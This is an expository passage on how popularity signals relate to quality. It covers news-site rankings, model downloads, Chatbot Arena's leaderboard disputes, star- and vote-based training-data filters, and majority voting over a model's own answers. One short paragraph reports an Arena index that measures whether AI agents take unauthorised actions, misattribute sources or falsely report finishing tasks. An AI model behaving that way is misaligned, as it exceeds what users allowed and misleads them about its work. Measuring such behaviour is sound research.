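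One likely reason for these fairly strong correlations is that both sites push old articles down. In Ciampaglia and colleagues' simulated market, an early leader could stay on top forever. Hacker News ranks articles by

(upvotes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

apart from some penalties. By this formula, an article with three upvotes after half an hour ranks level with one that has about 69 after ten hours. New articles therefore get some exposure at the expense of established ones.

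The correlations may also be somewhat too high. Stoddard calculated quality and popularity from the same votes, so a lucky run of votes raises both. The median Hacker News article in the data had 21 upvotes, and a count of that size varies by about 20% by chance alone. Stoddard also had trouble separating the effect of an article's position from that of its displayed score. For r/news and r/pics, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, so Stoddard dropped the score term for those two forums.

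The method's main limitation is that it doesn't work for articles that hardly anyone saw. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The correlation of 0.80 doesn't cover the other 3,500, some of which may have been excellent. Early votes matter most while few people have seen an article. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a later experiment in which a random early upvote raised a Reddit post's chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 24.6%.

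Users partly make up for this by reposting neglected links. Stoddard followed 61,110 YouTube videos that users posted to r/videos in 2012, and counted a post as popular if its score was in the top 10%. Among videos that had a popular post and more than a million YouTube views, 41% needed at least one repost to succeed. Users posted videos with that many views 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, three attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success. However, YouTube views also measure popularity, so reposting helped Reddit find videos that were popular elsewhere, which may not have been the best ones.

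### Downloads of language models

Hugging Face is a website where people publish language models for others to download. It hosts more than two million models, many of them fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further, often for a particular task. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of the models, or about 30, account for 95% of all downloads.

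Exploration takes much more effort here than on a news site. A user who wants to try an unpopular model has to download it, get it to run and check its answers to many questions. Model descriptions are often little help. Of the 24 best little-used models that Kahana and colleagues identified, 19 had no information about performance, and three had information only about unrelated tasks.

The researchers tested just over 2,000 models from four families, each descended from one base model. They compared models only within a family, so the candidates cost about the same to run. For each family, they selected the 300 most downloaded fine-tunes and 100 others at random. They did the same for adapters, which are small add-ons that modify a base model. Each model answered 2,500 questions, split equally among science, common sense, general knowledge, Python programming and school mathematics.

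Kahana and colleagues call a model a "hidden gem" if it is outside the top 1% by downloads but in the top 1% by performance, and beats every model in the most downloaded 1%. They found one in every model family for each subject and for overall performance. The table compares the popular official models with the best little-used ones. The best models in mathematics and overall may be different.

| Family | Mathematics: popular | Mathematics: little-used | Overall: popular | Overall: little-used |
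|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Some of these gains are too large to be luck, but the smallest ones could be. With 2,500 questions, the standard error of a score near 78% is about 0.8 percentage points, as large as the overall gain for Qwen2.5 7B. The winner is also the highest scorer among hundreds of models, so its score probably includes some good luck.

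The Llama model that scored 96.0% in mathematics was easier to find than most of the gems. It was an official fine-tune from the chipmaker Nvidia, and its description included a result on the same mathematics test, so a user searching the descriptions for a mathematics model could have found it. The same kind of search could have turned up only one other gem, a Qwen model whose description gave results in a different programming language. Most users may also have wanted a good all-round model, so the mathematics model's low download count doesn't necessarily mean that they chose badly.

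### When testing beats the popular choice

Most unpopular models were much worse than the popular ones. A model picked at random from the Llama family scored 60.1% overall, 11 percentage points below the popular one. The popular model ranked around 41st of 617 in that family and around 30th of 650 in the Qwen2.5 7B family. Popular models were probably also easier to use. About a quarter of the 1,600 full fine-tunes the researchers selected failed to download or run.

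Finding the best model is a bandit problem in which only the final choice matters. When a model gives bad answers during testing, the searcher loses only the resources used for the test. Kahana and colleagues started from an existing method called Sequential Halving. It tests every model on a few questions, drops the worse half, tests the remaining models on more questions, and repeats until one model is left.

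The first of their two changes was to cut the field to 100 models after the first round, because most uploads were so poor that a short test could rule them out. With an average budget of 50 questions per model, every model gets 30 questions in the first round. The survivors then get 75, 150, 300 and finally 600 questions each as their number shrinks.

Second, they asked all the models in a round the same questions. Otherwise one model might do better just because it got easier ones. Suppose two models get the same 60% of the questions right and the same 20% wrong. On the remaining 20%, model A is right three times in four and model B once in four, so their true scores are 75% and 65%. If each model gets a separate random set of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 9 percentage points. With shared questions, it is about 5 points if the models' mistakes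 on the remaining 20% are independent.

The table shows the average overall scores of the models chosen by each method:

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.8% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 60.1% |
| Popular model | 71.6% | 78.3% | 55.6% | 71.3% |
| 10 questions per model, shared equally | 67.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| 10 questions, standard Sequential Halving | 71.4% | 77.7% | 68.4% | 71.0% |
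| 10 questions, improved method | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| 50 questions, improved method | 72.9% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 73.6% |
| Best model available | 73.2% | 79.1% | 69.6% | 74.7% |

With 10 questions per model, most standard search methods did worse than taking the popular model. In the Qwen and Llama families, only one of the eight methods beat it, in just one family and by 0.1 percentage points. In the Mistral family, the official model was so weak that every search method improved on it.

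The improved method beat the popular choice in all four families even with 10 questions per model. With 50 questions per model, the model it chose had an average rank between 1.6 and 3.6, so it typically found one of the best three or four. With 10, most of the improvement came from the early cut to 100 models, and sharing questions made no clear difference.

Whether the search is worthwhile depends on the model family and on how many people can use the result. In the Llama family, asking each of 617 models 50 questions takes about 31,000 answers and gains 2.3 percentage points over the popular model. In the Qwen2.5 7B family, a similar effort gains 0.7 points. The popular model is a sensible default for one person with a small job, but the search may easily be worthwhile for a company that will use a model millions of times, or for a website that can publish the results for everyone. Testing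 all two million models on the site this way would take 100 million answers, and a new task would require new tests.

### Blind votes between chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The user sees no download counts or earlier votes. The site chooses which models appear, so a new model can receive votes without already ranking high on a list.

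Trying an unfamiliar model therefore takes the user almost no effort beyond reading its answer. The site bears most of the exploration cost, because it has a limited number of votes to divide among models and may lose visitors if it shows them too many bad answers.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes opponents' strength into account, because a model could get a high raw share of wins by facing weak opponents. It rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 10-point lead means 51%.

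The score also doesn't depend directly on how often a model appears, and more appearances only make it more precise. But hiding the names can't guarantee that people vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, introduced a ranking that corrects for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The correction estimates how much these features help an answer win, then compares models as if their answers had the same style. It can't adjust for features that nobody has measured, such as a flattering tone.

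### Publishing the best of several scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The team found that developers could test unreleased models under code names and keep the results private. Meta tested 27 such variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten between January and March.

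A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even if all the variants are equally good. Every score contains random error because it is based on a limited number of votes, and the highest score probably belongs to a variant with a favourable error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected inflation of the highest score is about 1.5 standard errors with 10 equally good variants and 2.0 with 27.

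A rough formula for the standard error of an Arena score is 347 / √n points, where n is the number of votes. This assumes evenly matched opponents with known scores and no ties. It gives about 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000, so the expected inflation is:

| Equal variants tested | In standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
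| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

An extra 22 points would raise a model's expected share of wins only from 50% to 53%, but on a crowded leaderboard it can move the model up several places. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

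LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores didn't really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher score is exploiting random variation.

LMArena's organisers made a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere in the same paper they reported about 50 points from testing twenty. The organisers pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

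Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the random error is also 10 points, the best of ten variants will score about 22 points above average, with about 11 points due to higher quality and 11 to luck. The Decoder quotes the organisers as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers match people's preferences. This is a fair defence of the genuine part of the gain if those preferences are a good measure of quality.

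New votes reduce the part of a variant's score that came from luck. If the first 3,000 votes inflate the score by 13 points and Arena adds 2,000 new votes, the expected inflation falls to about 8 points. It would fall to zero if Arena counted only the new votes. The true inflation for Meta's 27 variants is unknown because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores.

The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on the leaderboard was not the version that people could download. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). More votes would have made the entry's score more precise, but they would not have measured the version that people could download.

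### Unequal exposure and access to votes

Some developers' models also appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. The site favored popular options over exploration, as a user of a download site might.

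With a tenth as many votes, the standard error of a model's score is about three times as large. Extra exposure also gives developers more prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Their published figures give 8.9% to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to other models that anyone can download. The total, 38.6%, is close to the 40.9% that LMArena gave for open models when it objected to a claim that they had only 8.8%.

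To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of one small model for the same number of steps, replacing 0%, 30% or 70% of the usual training examples with data from Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
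|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't improve. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that developers can fit their models to Arena without making them better in general. The experiment gives stronger evidence that developers can fit models to Arena than that the models don't get better in general. Brief training on conversations could make a model a better assistant without teaching it new facts, so MMLU might miss a real improvement. LMArena objected that the experiment used an automatic judge and a fixed set of prompts, so it didn't measure the effect on actual Arena scores.

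Some direct evidence suggests that old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with plenty of recent data could therefore prepare for some of the questions that users would ask next.

Over longer periods, the mix of prompts changed considerably, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. This is a problem for models that the site no longer shows, because their scores come from comparisons on an older mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. In a small simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

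### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Under the current rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. If a developer offers early public access to a model on Arena and later releases a different version, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

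Developers may still test several variants in private, and they may withdraw an unreleased model, but not a public one, before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. The current rules include neither measure, so developers can still choose the best of many scores. Luck should affect that score less as the public model collects new votes.

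Arena's written rules now provide for more equal exposure. Under both the current rules and the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. The April version gave extra exposure for new or leading models as an example. The current version omits this example but still allows changes that improve users' experience. According to both, Arena reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores.

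Arena's leaderboard reports each model's rank along with the best and worst ranks consistent with the confidence intervals, so a reader can see when a model in third place might belong in eighth.

Arena sells detailed analyses of its users' votes to companies that develop models, so it now has a financial interest in retaining customers whose models it ranks. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

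Arena has also begun to rank models without asking people to compare every answer. According to its *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 it has offered rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. This makes it much easier to try a new model, but any mistaken tastes in the original votes can carry over to the new rankings.

In October 2026, Arena added an index of how AI agents behave when they carry out tasks for users. It measures whether they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely report finishing a task. People who vote on the result alone could easily miss all three.

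## Training language models on popular data

Kahana and colleagues could judge a finished language model by asking it a few dozen questions, but developers can't test a single web page as training data this way, because one page among billions has no measurable effect on the trained model. They have to choose a large set of pages, train a model on it and test the result, which is expensive. Stars, upvotes and links cost them almost nothing, because other people have already left them.

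In 2019, OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). In effect, Reddit's users reviewed the pages for free. The rule left out every page that nobody had posted to Reddit, and it could also miss good pages posted when few users were browsing.

### A controlled test of GitHub stars

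In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether code from popular projects makes better training data. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript files from GitHub. One model learned from all files that passed basic cleaning, and another only from files in repositories with at least 5 stars. Both trained on 118 billion tokens.

| | Java | JavaScript | Python |
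|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data left by the star filter | 33% | 25% | 35% |
| HumanEval problems, without and with the filter | 35%, 30% | 33%, 30% | 36%, 31% |
| MBPP problems, without and with the filter | 54%, 49% | 64%, 59% | 67%, 63% |
| Missing lines, without and with the filter | 64%, 54% | 61%, 57% | 42%, 37% |

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems with hidden tests. Scores on both are pass@100, the estimated chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests. The last row shows how often the model exactly reproduced a line that the researchers removed from the middle of a program.

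All nine scores fell. Ben Allal and colleagues report losses of 3 to 6 percentage points for pass@100 and 5 to 11 for missing lines. These ranges differ slightly from the table because the table's figures are rounded. They also tested three filters based on the files themselves, including one that removed more near-duplicates. These filters had small effects, more often good than bad.

The star filter removed 69% of the data, so the second model's training repeated the same files more often. If a token covers three or four bytes of code, the second model was trained on about four to six passes over its data, and the first on fewer than two. Repetition could explain some of the second model's worse performance. But the researchers argue that the smaller dataset is not the whole cause, because the two models' HumanEval scores diverged early in training.

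This argument is strongest for roughly the first fifth of training, when the second model still had new files to read. Both models had then read equal amounts of fresh code, so any difference had to come from which files they read. A more direct test would train a third model on a random sample as small as the star-filtered set. Each run took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors, or about 300 processor-days, so even small tests have a considerable exploration cost.

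The model trained on starred code was slightly better at describing Python functions, scoring 18.0 against 17.7 for overlap with the original descriptions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of Python in its data, though popular projects may also have better documentation. The model did worse on the programming problems, which require small, self-contained functions. Practice exercises contain many such functions and probably attract few stars, so the filter may have removed the code most useful for solving these problems.

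### Lower training loss, worse results

*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same threshold of 5 stars. The model trained on unfiltered code again did better on programming problems, although the model trained on starred code had a lower training loss, meaning it was better at predicting the text in its own training set.

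These two results are compatible because the models were predicting different text, and uniform text is easier to predict. A model trained on a million copies of one file would soon reach a loss near zero but learn almost nothing. When Huang and colleagues plotted the files by similarity, the starred code covered a narrower range than the full collection. They suggest that selecting by stars gives better files on average but reduces diversity. They also found plenty of well-structured code with useful algorithms in the original data.

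About 75% of the code files collected for OpenCoder were exact duplicates. From each group of duplicates, OpenCoder kept the copy with the most GitHub stars and the latest changes. This use of popularity is nearly harmless because every copy in a group has the same text.

### Why good items can make a poor set

Suppose a developer can include only three of these five documents in a model's training data. Here, a document's quality is the chance that training on it enables the model to solve problems on its topic.

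| Document | Topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | sorting | 0.90 |
| B | sorting | 0.90 |
| C | sorting | 0.85 |
| D | dates | 0.60 |
| E | networking | 0.50 |

The three best documents are all about sorting. If their effects are independent, the chance that the model learns to sort is 1 − (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.15), or 99.85%, so the expected number of topics it learns is roughly 1. With A, D and E instead, the expected number is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 2.0, about twice as many, although the mean quality of the documents is 0.67 instead of 0.88.

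Even if the popularity ranking matched quality perfectly, the developer would still choose A, B and C. That choice is a mistake because a document's value depends on what else is in the set. Faithfulness and average quality both treat items one at a time, so neither measure reflects this.

*DataComp-LM* shows with real data that adding sources developers usually consider good can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the web data they replace. The researchers replaced about a third of a web data set with such sources, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. They scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. The change raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, an older web collection, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for the researchers' own carefully filtered web data.

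The researchers also sorted web pages into five groups by PageRank, which scores a website by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. Models trained on a single group scored between 26.1 and 27.3, while a model trained on a random mixture of all five scored 27.8. If a data set were worth only the average of its items, the mixture should have scored between the best and worst groups. The result suggests that a data set can be worth more than that average, but if all six data sets were equally good, the mixture would still come first one time in six by chance.

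A filter that agreed more closely with careful human judgement did not select better training data. Sixteen AI students and professors labelled about 500 pages as good or bad for training, with three people judging each page. One filter, which used a language model to judge whether a page would be useful, gave a page they called good a higher score than one they called bad about 82% of the time. Several simpler classifiers did so only about 73% of the time, but models trained on the pages they selected scored above 31, compared with about 28.5 for models trained on the first filter's selection.

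The labels were noisy, as annotators agreed only 71% of the time on average, and 500 pages is a small sample. But the annotators hadn't seen any votes or download counts, so neither copying nor unequal exposure can explain the result. The researchers suspect that people judging pages individually would choose a data set with too little variety.

### Learning what approved text looks like

The best filter in *DataComp-LM* used votes, since it was a classifier trained partly on top-scoring answers from the Reddit forum ELI5. To qualify as an example, a question needed a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and its top-scoring answer needed a score of at least 5. If several answers tied for the top score, *DataComp-LM* used the longest.

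The researchers compared several choices of positive examples by training models with 7 billion parameters on the top-scoring 10% of pages:

| Positive examples for the classifier | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |
| No classifier | 38.3 |

OpenWebText2 is a public re-creation of GPT-2's training set, extended to later years. It therefore depends on Reddit votes, as the ELI5 examples do, but the two ended up at opposite ends of the table. People upvote links for being newsworthy or funny as well as informative, whereas a high-scoring ELI5 answer has usually explained something. The test tasks also consist largely of questions, which may have favored question-and-answer text. Because the winning classifier used a mixture, we can't tell from the comparison how much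 the Reddit votes contributed.

The classifier is simple. It uses the words and pairs of words in a page to estimate how likely the page is to belong with the positive examples rather than with ordinary web text.

A classifier trained on voters' choices can find useful pages that the voters never saw, while a filter that keeps only approved pages cannot. Suppose there are a million pages, of which 100,000 are useful, and voters have seen a random 20,000, including 2,000 useful ones. Even if they judge perfectly, the filter will keep only those 2,000. If the classifier accepts 80% of all useful pages and 5% of the others, it will keep 80,000 useful pages and 45,000 that aren't useful. This set is less pure, but it contains 40 times as many useful pages and can cover subjects that the voters never reached.

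An early upvote can decide whether an answer qualifies as a training example. Across 100,000 examples, the effects of this luck mostly cancel out because the lucky answers have little wording in common, but the effects of tastes that voters share, such as a liking for a confident tone, remain.

Stricter thresholds worked better here. Keeping the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The star filter removed a smaller share of its data but did harm, so the share removed doesn't determine whether a filter helps. The amount of varied text that remains also matters, and even a tenth of the web covers a great deal.

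### Choosing which pages to crawl

Popularity can affect a data set before any filtering begins. A crawler, which is a program that collects web pages by following links, needs a rule for which links to follow first. Common Crawl, the public archive behind many training sets, gives priority to well-linked pages. In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) compared this approach with one that follows links from the pages that the *DataComp-LM* classifier rates as most useful for training.

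The researchers simulated the crawls on a snapshot of 900 million English pages. Each crawl started from 10,000 random pages and produced a training set of 20 million pages. Some crawls fetched twice as many pages and kept the half that the classifier scored highest. They then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each set and tested it on nearly the same tasks as in *DataComp-LM*.

| How the crawler chose pages | Pages fetched | Model's score |
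|---|---|---|
| Most links | 20 million | 15.6 |
| At random | 20 million | 17.5 |
| Most links, best half kept | 40 million | 18.7 |
| At random, best half kept | 40 million | 19.6 |
| Estimated training value | about 46 million | 21.3 |
| Sample from the best tenth of the whole snapshot | 900 million | 22.4 |

Choosing pages by popularity was worse than choosing at random. The simulation gave the crawler each page's final link count from the start, whereas a real crawler has to discover links as it goes, so missing information about popularity can't explain the result. Link counts had little to do with the classifier's scores. High-scoring pages tended to link to other high-scoring pages, which is why following their links worked.

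Yu and colleagues report that their method matches a link-based crawl while collecting only 21% as many pages. That figure compares their 20 million pages with the 96 million they estimate a link-based crawler would need, extrapolating beyond their largest crawl. It also leaves out part of the exploration cost, because the classifier can't score a page until the crawler has fetched it. Counting every fetched page raises the figure to 48%. That is still a large reduction, and the other crawlers did not match the method even with 80 million pages. However, the models were small, and the method has not been tested on the live web, where crawlers must also return to pages that change and limit how often they visit each site.

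### What developers use now

In recent work, developers often have a language model score the files. *Seed-Coder* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes one such filter. A large language model first rated about 222,000 code files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. The developers then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, which made it practical to score all the code they had collected from GitHub. On test files, the smaller model's predictions were off by an average of 0.9 points.

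The filter removed only about the lowest-scoring 10% of files, to preserve diversity. In tests during training, it gave better results than minimal rules alone. Those tests didn't include a star filter, so they don't directly show whether scores or stars are the better signal. However, a scorer can rate a file that nobody has starred, and a mild threshold avoids most of the coverage loss that the star filters caused.

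Model-based scores also have biases. ByteDance's developers rated web pages about code and found that online shops and documentation sites scored high because of their tidy formatting, while forums scored low despite containing valuable discussions. A single threshold would have removed too many forum pages, so the developers set different thresholds and sampling rates for different kinds of site. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) used classifiers to score text and code, but also checked that code files had valid syntax and ran some of them.

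Some developers still filter by popularity, as with the 10-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM*. *Seed-Coder* has stricter requirements for its data about whole software projects. It includes 74 million code changes from 140,000 repositories, each with at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies made by other users), 100 recorded changes and 100 days of maintenance. One likely reason for using stars here is that a whole project takes more work to assess than a single file. Someone has to install the project and everything it depends on to find out whether its tests work, and stars help to narrow down the candidates.

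Popularity also affects which tasks models are tested on. *SWE-Compass* (2025), a benchmark for programming agents, added tasks from recently maintained repositories with working tests, at least 500 stars and more than 200 forks. Training on popular code may appear more effective on such a benchmark than on one drawn from ordinary projects, because the training data and the test tasks were selected by similar criteria.

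## Majority vote among a model's own answers

Stars, upvotes and links come from people, but developers can also collect votes from a language model itself. When a model picks each word partly at random, it may give different answers to the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many answers and keeping the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM model scored 56.5% with a single answer in which it always chose the most probable next word, and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples per question.

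The model writes each sample without access to the others, so it can't copy earlier answers the way people copy earlier choices in an informational cascade. Popularity doesn't affect exposure either, and the only exploration cost is that of generating another sample.

Wang and colleagues expected the method to work because correct reasoning tends to lead to one answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. A correct answer can then win with far fewer than half the votes. But if many samples contain the same mistake, the resulting wrong answer can win.

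### What happens with more samples

Suppose a model gets question A right 40% of the time, and its most common wrong answer comes up 35% of the time. On question B, it is right 30% of the time, and its most common wrong answer comes up 45% of the time. On both questions, the other 25% of samples are mistakes so varied that no two agree. The table shows how often the majority vote is right:

| Samples | Question A | Question B | Average |
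|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 57% | 29% | 43% |
| 100 | 72% | 4% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0% | 48% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Ten samples are enough to eliminate the scattered mistakes, which helps on A and does little harm on B. With 100 samples, the vote on B has almost settled on the wrong answer, while the vote on A is still uncertain because its two leading answers are closer together. To pick the leading answer 95% of the time, the vote needs about 90 samples on B and about 800 on A. With enough samples, average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, but the vote on B is always wrong.

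Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that the majority vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Chen and colleagues saw this when they asked GPT-3.5 to check 500 factual claims and varied the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, a single sample was right 67% of the time, so voting helped. On another, the correct answer had a probability of 34% and a wrong one 56%, so voting lowered accuracy.

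A simple example shows why accuracy can rise before it declines. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample, 64.6% with a majority vote of three and 51% with a majority vote of 101. A few samples are enough to get most of the easy questions right, and after that more samples mainly lower accuracy on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues showed that a developer can estimate the best number of samples from a small set of questions with known answers.

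### Do models prefer famous answers?

Voting fails when a model repeats the same mistake across its answers, and one possible cause is a bias towards famous names. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested for this bias with multiple-choice questions about people, places and other facts. They changed the wrong options while keeping the question and correct answer fixed, and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views.

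In the hardest version, all three wrong options were more famous than the correct one. Across 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, choosing a famous option was strongly negatively correlated with being right. But the design largely guarantees this result, because every mistake in that version means choosing a more famous option, so even a model that guessed at random would show a negative correlation.

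Changes in accuracy are better evidence. These results are for 874 questions that require several steps of reasoning:

| Model | Random wrong options | More famous wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% |

Famous wrong options lowered the accuracy of the three commercial models by 6 to 7 percentage points but did not lower that of the three small models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name can be easier to rule out when it has little to do with the question. With one very famous wrong option and two moderately famous ones, the small models' accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points.

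Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't shrink as models get larger, because the correlation stayed between −0.82 and −0.89 across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. But the design produces much of that correlation, so its stability is weak evidence about the effect of size. They also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have a weaker bias. One of these, o1-mini, had the weakest correlation, at −0.41, but its accuracy fell only one or two points less than that of the other commercial models, a difference that could be due to chance.

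The researchers also looked at questions that five of the open models had answered correctly without seeing any options. When the correct answer appeared beside three that were more famous, the models chose it only 52% of the time. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of these mistakes, though the multiple-choice format may account for some of them. If a model picks the same famous wrong name in most of its samples, a majority vote will pick it even more reliably.

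### Using the majority answer as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the vote to train the model, in a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to a question. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the updated model writes the answers for the next vote. Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the test questions, but without the correct answers.

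| Accuracy before and after training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 35.6%, 68.1% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 32.6%, 59.3% | 55.8%, 83.2% | 33.2%, 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 23.3%, 32.3% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |

The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. The gains on GPQA were small, perhaps because wrong answers match more often on a multiple-choice test.

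After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote, so the training did more than teach the model to repeat its majority answers. But some of the improvement probably came from better formatting. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 26% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% on those of medium difficulty, which suggests that it was losing marks for reasons other than its mathematics. Training raised these scores to 71% and 76% and shortened the average answer to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624.

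### How the feedback works

Using votes as rewards lets earlier votes influence later ones, which doesn't happen when answers are sampled independently. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They proved that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 100%.

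Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 1.5. On question B, the wrong majority answer grows from 45% of samples to 86% after five rounds and 98% after ten. By round ten, the correct answer has fallen from 30% to about 1%, and nearly half of all batches of 64 samples don't contain it. After 15 rounds, that share rises to about 90%.

The vote can also fail on question A. In the first round, a vote among 64 samples picks the wrong answer about a third of the time, and the reward then makes that answer more likely to win again. For questions with two possible answers, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that an even split is unstable, because training reinforces whichever answer gets ahead. Larger samples make a wrong vote less likely on question A but more likely on question B.

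### Why training on wrong votes can still help

This arithmetic treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own samples accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

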